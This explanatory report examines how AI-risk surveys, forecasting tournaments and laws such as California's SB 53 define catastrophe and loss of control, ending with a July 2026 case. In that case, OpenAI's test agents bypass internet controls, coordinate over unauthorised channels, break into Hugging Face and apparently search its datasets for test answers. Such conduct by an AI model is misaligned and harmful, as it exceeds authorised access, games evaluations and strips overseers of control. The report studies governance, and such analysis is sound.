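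Chance and rounding don't fully explain the answers, because the narrower version, which asked about loss of control, should have drawn lower ones. For example, people could deliberately use AI to cause extinction without anyone losing control of it. In the same survey, 73% of respondents thought there should be substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Respondents who thought such misuse could end humanity had a reason to give a lower number for the loss-of-control version, but the answers show no sign of a drop.

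One possible reason is that the added detail makes the story easier to picture. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a specific story more likely than a general one that includes it. A flood caused by an earthquake may sound more likely than a flood. "Future AI advances" is abstract, while "human inability to control" AI systems suggests how the disaster would happen.

Some respondents may also have misread the question, taking the inability to control AI as given and estimating how likely catastrophe would then be. Someone who sees a 50% chance that humans can't control AI, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they can't, should answer 10%, but would answer 20% on the mistaken reading. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, though interviews in which respondents explained their answers might.

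### How the answer format changes the number

The answers to the "extremely bad" question are similarly puzzling. It covers any extremely bad effect and assumes that very capable AI will exist, so one would expect higher answers than for the compound outcome. Instead, its mean was 9%, against 16.2% for the general version of the compound question. Differences between respondents cannot easily explain this gap, because the people who answered the general version were randomly chosen from the same group.

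The question format may explain the difference. For the "extremely bad" question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of which were neutral or good. For the compound question, they typed a single number without seeing any alternatives. Some of the difference could also come from disasters caused by less capable AI, which only the compound question covers. Grace and colleagues take the similar answers to suggest that most of the extremely bad futures people imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians fit that interpretation, but the means do not, because the mean for extinction or disempowerment is higher than the mean for all extremely bad outcomes.

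Surveys that ask similar questions can still get different results. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that another group of researchers asked a similar but not identical question about extremely bad effects and got a median of 2%.

The most extreme evidence comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

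If AI researchers reacted the same way, the survey's 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that they did. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. Researchers who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably met other small probabilities in doing so, gave similar or slightly higher answers. Grace also knows of only one study that found such a large effect.

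These replies are a good answer to the idea that people entered the wrong number. They are weaker if respondents had no settled belief and made up an estimate on the spot, because the examples and the format could then shape the belief itself. In that case, neither 5% nor 1 in 20 million would be the respondent's "real" view. Grace similarly asks whether answers given after such examples are any more reliable than ordinary ones.

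The wording of a question affects AI researchers' forecasts. Those who estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence by set dates put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who named a date for set probabilities put it 17 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations, although the two achievements sound nearly the same.

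### The 85% who did not respond

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the questions and connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have an interest in such risks, paid for the 2023 survey. Researchers who already feared AI may have been more eager to take part.

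AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so people who found talk of extinction absurd didn't quit in large numbers when they came to it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median estimate for the compound outcome was still 5%. Much of the funders' money went to paying respondents, which anyone who wanted a biased sample would have had little reason to do.

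The researchers also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Women, people in industry, people in Asia and highly cited authors were less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, so including more of them would probably have raised the overall result.

This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5% median. It can't rule out a milder bias, because nobody knows what the other 85% think. If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be about 31% instead of 47%. That is a large error, but almost a third of the field would still give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable.

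One table in the paper's appendix, which seems to show a much stronger link between interest and worry, probably contains a mistake. According to the table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 38% unless almost nobody in the middle group gave such an answer.

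Self-selection can matter a great deal in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the compound question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample. However, the organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the audience.

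*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose a career in AI may overestimate what the technology can do, which is a less obvious selection effect. They also have no track record of predicting events like these. Grace and her colleagues agree that AI researchers are not forecasting experts. She defends the surveys on narrower grounds, saying that they disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it. Most of the problems with wording don't affect that conclusion, since it holds whether the median is 2% or 10%.

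### Not "a 5% chance of extinction"

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances* reported that, according to AI researchers, there is "a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. This omits disempowerment, which the survey question combined with extinction. It also makes the median of a very wide range of answers sound like an agreed estimate. The survey's own paper encourages the omission by presenting these results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

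In the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, at least half of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general version of the question gave a 5% or higher chance that AI will at some point cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Estimating the chance of extinction alone requires a question about deaths, such as the questions in forecasting tournaments that set a numerical threshold.

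## Forecasting tournaments: how a broader outcome and a longer horizon narrow disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute asks separately about mass death and extinction and sets a numerical threshold for each. In 2022, it ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. The following year, it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them about several outcomes over several periods. How much they disagreed depended on which outcome and period they were asked about.

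### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and experts worked together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. The organisers gave participants incentives to share persuasive arguments.

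The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. A disaster that left 6,000 survivors would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, even though it killed more than 99.9999% of people.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' figure is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so the ratio is smaller for the broader outcome. Both questions end in 2100, so the time horizon cannot explain the smaller ratio. But in percentage points, the gap is larger for catastrophe (9.9 points) than for extinction (2.6 points).

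Neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics thought the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts included too few people who understood machine learning. Others suspected the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

### Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a second project, which tested these explanations in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

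The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

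The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks and held one-on-one video calls in which each summarised the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could describe the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain much of the disagreement.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. No sceptic ended above 2%, and no concerned participant ended below 2.4%.

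The debate explained little of even this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, now putting their likelihood at 10%. That forecast fell because the question did not count such futures, not because the participant had become more confident that humans would stay in control.

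### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The question counted two kinds of event as an existential catastrophe. One was human extinction. The other was an "unrecoverable collapse", which could happen in either of two ways:

- the world's annual economic output stays below $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without interruption
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without interruption.

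The collapse had to begin before 2100. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. It would not count as a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital beings.

The economic limit is stricter than it may look. If 8 billion people shared $1 trillion, each would have $125 a year, so output could hardly stay that low without mass death. One sceptic changed a forecast twice, each time partly because of a closer reading of the definition. The sceptic first raised it from 0.1% after noticing that a collapse could count even if the last humans died well after 2100, then lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after calculating that the economic limit implied the death of at least 85% of the population.

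The definition leaves out most forms of disempowerment. Suppose that AI systems take over the world, confine two million people to a reserve and run a booming economy. The population is above 1 million, so this is a catastrophe only if output is below $1 trillion. The definition does not specify whether output produced by AI outside human control counts. This world is not a catastrophe if that output counts, but it is one if only human output counts and the people in the reserve each produce $10,000 a year, for a total of $20 billion. The researchers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia.

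In a separate question about loss of influence, the project asked participants when, if ever, they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The definition also required AI to be at least as dominant over humans as humans were over other species in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and says a better one could make the forecasts more useful. A world in which people willingly leave most decisions to trustworthy AI advisers might count as a takeover, and it is unclear how to classify one in which humans and machines have merged. Some participants said they did not necessarily see displacement as bad.

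### From 170-fold to 1.3-fold

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey on a wider range of outcomes. It included a set of six severe harms:

- people deliberately use AI to cause extinction
- AI deliberately causes extinction
- AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect
- AI, or people using it, reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level without causing extinction
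- people use AI in ways that make life very bad for the survivors
- AI makes life very bad without anyone directing it to.

Life counted as "very bad" if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
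| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| At least one of the six harms | By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Existential catastrophe | Within 1,000 years | Not asked | Not asked | – | – |
| At least one of the six harms | Within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The ratio falls from about 170 (20 ÷ 0.12) in the first row to about 1.3 (40 ÷ 30) in the last, where people who seemed to disagree almost completely about the danger of AI give fairly similar forecasts.

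Some of this narrowing is automatic. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so once the sceptics give 30%, no estimate can be more than about 3.3 times theirs. On a question as broad as whether AI will ever contribute to a disaster, both groups would presumably answer close to 100%. That agreement would be little evidence that they agreed on anything more specific.

How the researchers chose the groups probably also contributed to the narrowing. They selected people for their views on extinction or existential catastrophe by 2100, which made a large gap on that question almost certain. Groups chosen for extreme answers to one question will usually be closer together on another. A random sample of experts and superforecasters might therefore show less narrowing, as in the 2022 tournament, where the ratio fell only from 7.9 for extinction to 5.6 for catastrophe.

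The ratio of 170 is also imprecise, because it depends on very small probabilities that the sceptics found hard to estimate. One sceptic raised a forecast a hundredfold and admitted to making the final revision with "very little in the way of logic". Another found that their answers to Carlsmith's series of questions implied a probability about one hundredth as large as their direct forecast. Using the groups' mean forecasts (23.8% and 0.46%) instead of their medians reduces the ratio to about 52.

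### Similar totals made up of different harms

The survey's separate figures suggest that the two groups have different harms in mind. The sceptics' median forecasts for harm by 2100 are about 0.05% for the three kinds of extinction together, 1% for a halving of the population, and 6.5% for the two kinds of very bad life. These add up to almost 7.6%, their figure for at least one of the six harms. The sceptics therefore seem worried mainly about misery, for example under a government that uses AI to watch everyone.

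The concerned group's medians are 15.5% for extinction, 5% for a halving of the population and 3% for very bad lives. These add up to 23.5%, below the group's overall median of 35%, because medians of separate answers need not add up to the median of the total. Even so, extinction makes up most of the concerned group's figure. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to both kinds of very bad life.

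These differences matter for policy because a government trying to prevent what the sceptics fear might restrict surveillance, whereas one that shared the concerned group's fears might restrict the most capable AI systems. The survey did not ask for separate figures for misery and extinction over 1,000 years, so the sceptics' 30% could be mostly one or the other, or a mixture.

The six harms do not include a loss of human influence. If AI systems made every important decision but people rated their lives at 8 out of 10, this would count as a good outcome in the survey. A broader set of harms can still omit an outcome that other assessors would call an existential catastrophe.

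### Was it the outcome or the time horizon?

The first and last rows of the table differ in both outcome and time horizon, so comparing them cannot show which change narrowed the gap. The full report also gives participants' probabilities for the six harms by 2100, which makes it possible to partly separate the two effects. With the horizon fixed at 2100, the broader outcome reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6, a factor of about 36. Extending the horizon to 1,000 years then reduces it from 4.6 to 1.3, a factor of about 3.5. On this calculation, the broader outcome accounts for most of the narrowing.

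The result is different when disagreement is measured in percentage points. Broadening the outcome increases the gap from 19.9 to 27.4 points, and extending the horizon then reduces it to 10. By this measure, only the longer horizon brought the groups closer.

The calculation in ratios also depends on changing the outcome first. Changing the horizon first would require forecasts of existential catastrophe within 1,000 years, which the researchers did not collect. The concerned group would probably have given a figure only a little above 20%, since they expected few harms of any kind after 2100, but the sceptics' figure is much harder to guess. If the sceptics had said 10% and the concerned group 22%, the longer horizon alone would have reduced the ratio from 167 to about 2. If the sceptics had instead said 0.2%, the ratio would still have been 110. The report's forecasts are therefore not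 enough to determine how much of the narrowing each change caused.

The forecasts by period do show that the groups expect harm at different times.

| At least one of the six harms occurs | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never within the 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Adding the first three rows gives 39% for the concerned group and about 40% for the sceptics, so the small remaining gap may come only from asking separately about the chance of no harm. The labels "concerned" and "sceptical" fit the groups' views on this century but not on later ones, for which the sceptics' figures imply the higher risk. If humanity reaches 2100 without suffering any of the six harms, the concerned group's figures imply a 6% chance of at least one later (4 ÷ 65), and the sceptics' figures imply about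 35% (32 ÷ 92.4).

### Why the sceptics expect AI to take longer

Sceptics and concerned participants disagree little about whether people will build powerful AI, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The concerned group's median forecast for when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the sceptics answered "never", which suggests that they thought displacement less likely than not. The groups disagree sharply about whether displacement will happen by 2100, but this disagreement largely disappears over 1,000 years, since both medians fall before 3023. Because the outcome is the same at both horizons, this is evidence that a longer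 horizon can narrow disagreement even without a broader outcome.

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even if AI can do 95% of cognitive work, the remaining tasks may be important and hard to automate, as unusual traffic situations have been for self-driving cars. Machines may also take longer to master physical skills than intellectual ones, and an AI system would need physical skills to control resources directly. People might also build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or because they collectively decide not to. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

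The first two reasons may explain a delay of decades, but it is less clear why they would justify a delay of 350 years. The researchers list the gap between powerful AI and displacement as a question for further work. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned partly from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

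One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Another asked why an AI system that could live forever would hurry to kill everyone within a period that happens to match a human lifetime. A moderator replied that the universe is expanding, so any delay puts some resources permanently out of reach, and that humans might build a rival system in the meantime. The second reason seems stronger, because a rival could take a large share of the resources, while a short delay would lose almost none of them by Greenblatt's estimate.

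The forecasts also suggest that the concerned group's answer would have been much higher if the main question had been about influence. Someone who held both of the group's median views would think displacement more likely than not by 2045, but would give existential catastrophe only a 20% chance by 2100. That person would therefore give at least a 30% chance to worlds in which AI displaces humans without causing their extinction or a permanent collapse. An assessor with the same beliefs who regarded all displacement as a disaster would report a risk of over 50%.

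Many of the sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. At 1%, the expected toll would be about 48 million deaths.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions that turn out to be accurate. Most of the evidence about their accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead did better than simple extrapolation on some types of question but were much less accurate than over short periods. No comparable record exists for forecasts a century or a millennium ahead.

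The tournament's short-term questions have given some early results. Superforecasters had predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had said 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

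This is a reason to give less weight to the sceptics' timing, since all 11 had taken part in the 2022 tournament and nine were superforecasters. The effect on their estimates of harm could still be modest. Suppose AI advances and the harms they feared all come 20 years earlier than they assumed. If their 12% for 2100–2200 is spread evenly over that century, 2.4 points move to before 2100. Their estimate for the six harms by then rises from 7.6% to 10%, still far below the concerned group's 35%. Faster progress would change their estimates more if it also left society less time to respond.

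The March 2026 Metaculus forecast that Growiec and Prettner cite includes about 3 percentage points of risk from AI, close to the 3% that AI experts gave for extinction in 2022. The forecast doesn't show which group in the adversarial collaboration is right, because nobody can score it yet either.

Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the question. The sceptics gave a 99.88% probability that no existential catastrophe would occur by then, and the concerned group gave 80%. If none occurs, the result will favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1, which is weak evidence. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. An unrecoverable collapse could leave survivors, but they would need to wait a million years to confirm that it was unrecoverable.

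Broader outcomes have an advantage here because people can survive some of them. If AI caused one of the six harms without causing extinction, survivors could say that the concerned group had considered the set of harms 4.6 times as likely as the sceptics had. This evidence would come too late to prevent that harm, but it could inform decisions about later risks.

Rosenberg and colleagues also worked with the participants to list about 250 possible "cruxes", developments that would change people's estimates of existential catastrophe. Most of these could happen by 2030. The crux that would bring the groups' estimates closest together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in realistic conditions.

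For example, one sceptic gave existential catastrophe a 0.2% chance and one concerned participant gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A positive finding by the testers would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly would. If there was no such finding by 2030, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points, so most of the disagreement would remain in either case. The researchers combined the two participants' forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly 5% smaller than before.

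People may also be unreliable at predicting how new evidence would change their minds. The researchers asked how the risk of existential catastrophe would change if AI caused two disasters of increasing severity by 2030. In forecasts made in ten minutes, these disasters were among the developments that would worry the concerned group most. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median concerned participant expected the disasters to lower the risk, presumably by prompting a strong response. One concerned participant put the risk after such disasters at 90% and another at 6%.

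A range might represent such uncertainty better than a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. A forecaster could similarly give the lowest probability the evidence supports and the highest it doesn't rule out. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% could then both lie within one person's range. That person would still need separate ranges for extinction by 2100 and for misery within 1,000 years, because the evidence about each is different.

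## Thresholds in laws and company rules, tested on the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

A law has to specify when a company must act. Recent AI laws do this with thresholds for deaths, injuries or dollars, which are much lower than the thresholds in forecasting questions. California's best-known threshold is 50 people, while the forecasting tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is 10% of humanity, about 16 million times as high.

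In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No deaths have been reported, so the intrusion is a good test of which definitions cover a real failure of control that kills nobody.

### California's 50 people or billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property.

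All of this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act, such as theft or assault, that would be a crime if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

California uses this definition both before and after harm occurs. Even if no model has ever harmed anyone, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

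The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

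The following invented cases show how these rules combine. In each one, a model evades its developer's control without deceiving the developer, and the developer could have foreseen the risk.

| What happens | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|
| One person breaks a wrist | Yes, as a loss of control causing bodily injury |
| The model destroys $900 million of data, with no injuries | No |
| The model destroys $1.1 billion of data, with no injuries | Yes, as harm from a catastrophic risk |
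| Thirty separate incidents each destroy $100 million of data, with no injuries | No, although the total is $3 billion |

A broken wrist can therefore trigger a report even though $900 million of damage does not. Requiring a single incident also excludes gradual disempowerment, since people could lose nearly all their influence without any one event causing the loss.

Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments that limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

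### Rules in New York, Europe and OpenAI

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's choices matter elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same words, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, but the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. It could not have applied to an incident in July 2026.

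New York gives companies less time to report incidents than California does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the act keeps a 72-hour limit. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

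The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control without specifying a number of deaths or dollars. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the code covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources of these risks include deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

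Companies that sign the code must always assess the risk of loss of control, along with the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CSET explains that they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until each risk is acceptable. The code covers incident reporting separately, so a company may have to assess a risk without having to report every event related to it.

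California also requires large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Both figures are far above California's. But OpenAI applies its safeguards once a model has certain abilities, without waiting for harm on this scale.

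OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Reaching that level required stronger safeguards even if Astra had never attacked anyone.

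| Rule | Threshold of harm | Must it come from one incident? | Is loss of control enough? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion; any bodily injury for a loss of control | Yes, for the 50 people or $1 billion | Not for reporting | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Not for reporting | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours |
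| EU code | None in the definition of loss of control | No | Yes, for risk assessment | Assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Abilities are the trigger | Strengthen safeguards |

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties. It includes risk tiers for the same four dangers as the EU code, among them loss of control, and a procedure for reporting incidents to outside authorities. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the thresholds in that framework may change.

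### How serious must a loss of control be?

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of independent experts, has changed its definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, such systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

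If people could stop a rogue AI system only by turning off a country's electricity for a month, they would have a clear path to regaining control, so the case would arguably fall outside the 2025 wording. It would fit the 2026 wording because that path would be extremely costly. Neither version requires deaths. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even an irreversible loss of control might leave humanity alive but completely marginalised, which would be permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

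*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss of control by severity and persistence. In increasing order, the grades are "deviation", "bounded loss of control" and "strict loss of control". An incident can rank high on one measure and low on the other. For example, an AI system could hide on a university's servers for a year but only waste electricity, or it could disable a hospital for just an hour.

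*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 5 used by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The levels are meant as early warnings, so officials can use them before anyone knows how an incident will end. The institute considers control lost when the operator can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or return the system to a safe state. In the institute's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, a researcher describes how problems may first appear in controlled research, then in products, and finally across society.

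*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that work on loss of control does not define control itself, and includes in this criticism the study that grades loss of control by severity and persistence. The paper also argues that humans can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, a malfunctioning AI system might disrupt communications so badly that nobody could direct a country's response to a flood. Humans would have lost influence without any AI system acquiring resources.

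### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

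About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can take actions, so many agents can be copies of the same model. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The agents also accessed the systems of other outside organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

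The agents were apparently trying to do well in a test. Hugging Face's technical review found that they had searched its datasets for answers (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is evidence against an attempt to do damage or seize power, but it does not affect whether the access was authorised.

The known harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena found little monetary loss and no physical injury, but they wrote in July, before the fuller reports. KQED reported that when OpenAI first acknowledged its role, it was still unclear whether any customer or partner data had been taken. Hugging Face also had to investigate the intrusion, which is a burden even if nothing was taken.

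OpenAI regained control, as far as its own account shows. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the company found that its agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

Independent researchers have examined only part of these events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. It can help in judging what the agents did, but it does not cover the containment a week later or the warning signs that Axios says OpenAI missed in earlier weeks. OpenAI (2026) says it also used outside advisers, including the security company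 CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done.

### Which definitions the intrusion meets

The sources establish that AI agents entered systems without authorisation and that OpenAI failed to keep them within the limits it had set. Deciding which definitions these facts meet takes some interpretation. An official has given a view on California's reporting threshold, but the other classifications in the table are inferences from the reported facts.

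| Definition | Does the intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to resources | Yes |
| Temporary loss of control by the developer | Yes |
| The kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Yes, a cyberattack without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control |
| SB 53's thresholds for harm | No, on the known facts |
| SB 53's deception category | Unclear |
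| The EU code's description of loss of control | Yes, at least for the ability to direct the models |
| The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* definition | Probably not, because OpenAI seems to have regained control without extreme cost |
| The *Playbook*'s grades | Probably a deviation |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | No |
| AI takeover, permanent disempowerment or extinction | No |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena are less certain because of the deception category. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen information, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, outsiders did not have enough information to tell whether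 the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI reported in August that the agents used unauthorised channels to communicate, which makes deception somewhat more plausible, although an unauthorised channel is not necessarily hidden. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably falls outside the exception for tests.

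The hardest condition to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that agents that break into one company might break into a more important one and cause more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think the limited harm at Hugging Face is far from such an event. A regulator would need to know much more about what the agents could have done, but a reporting law exists partly to provide that information.

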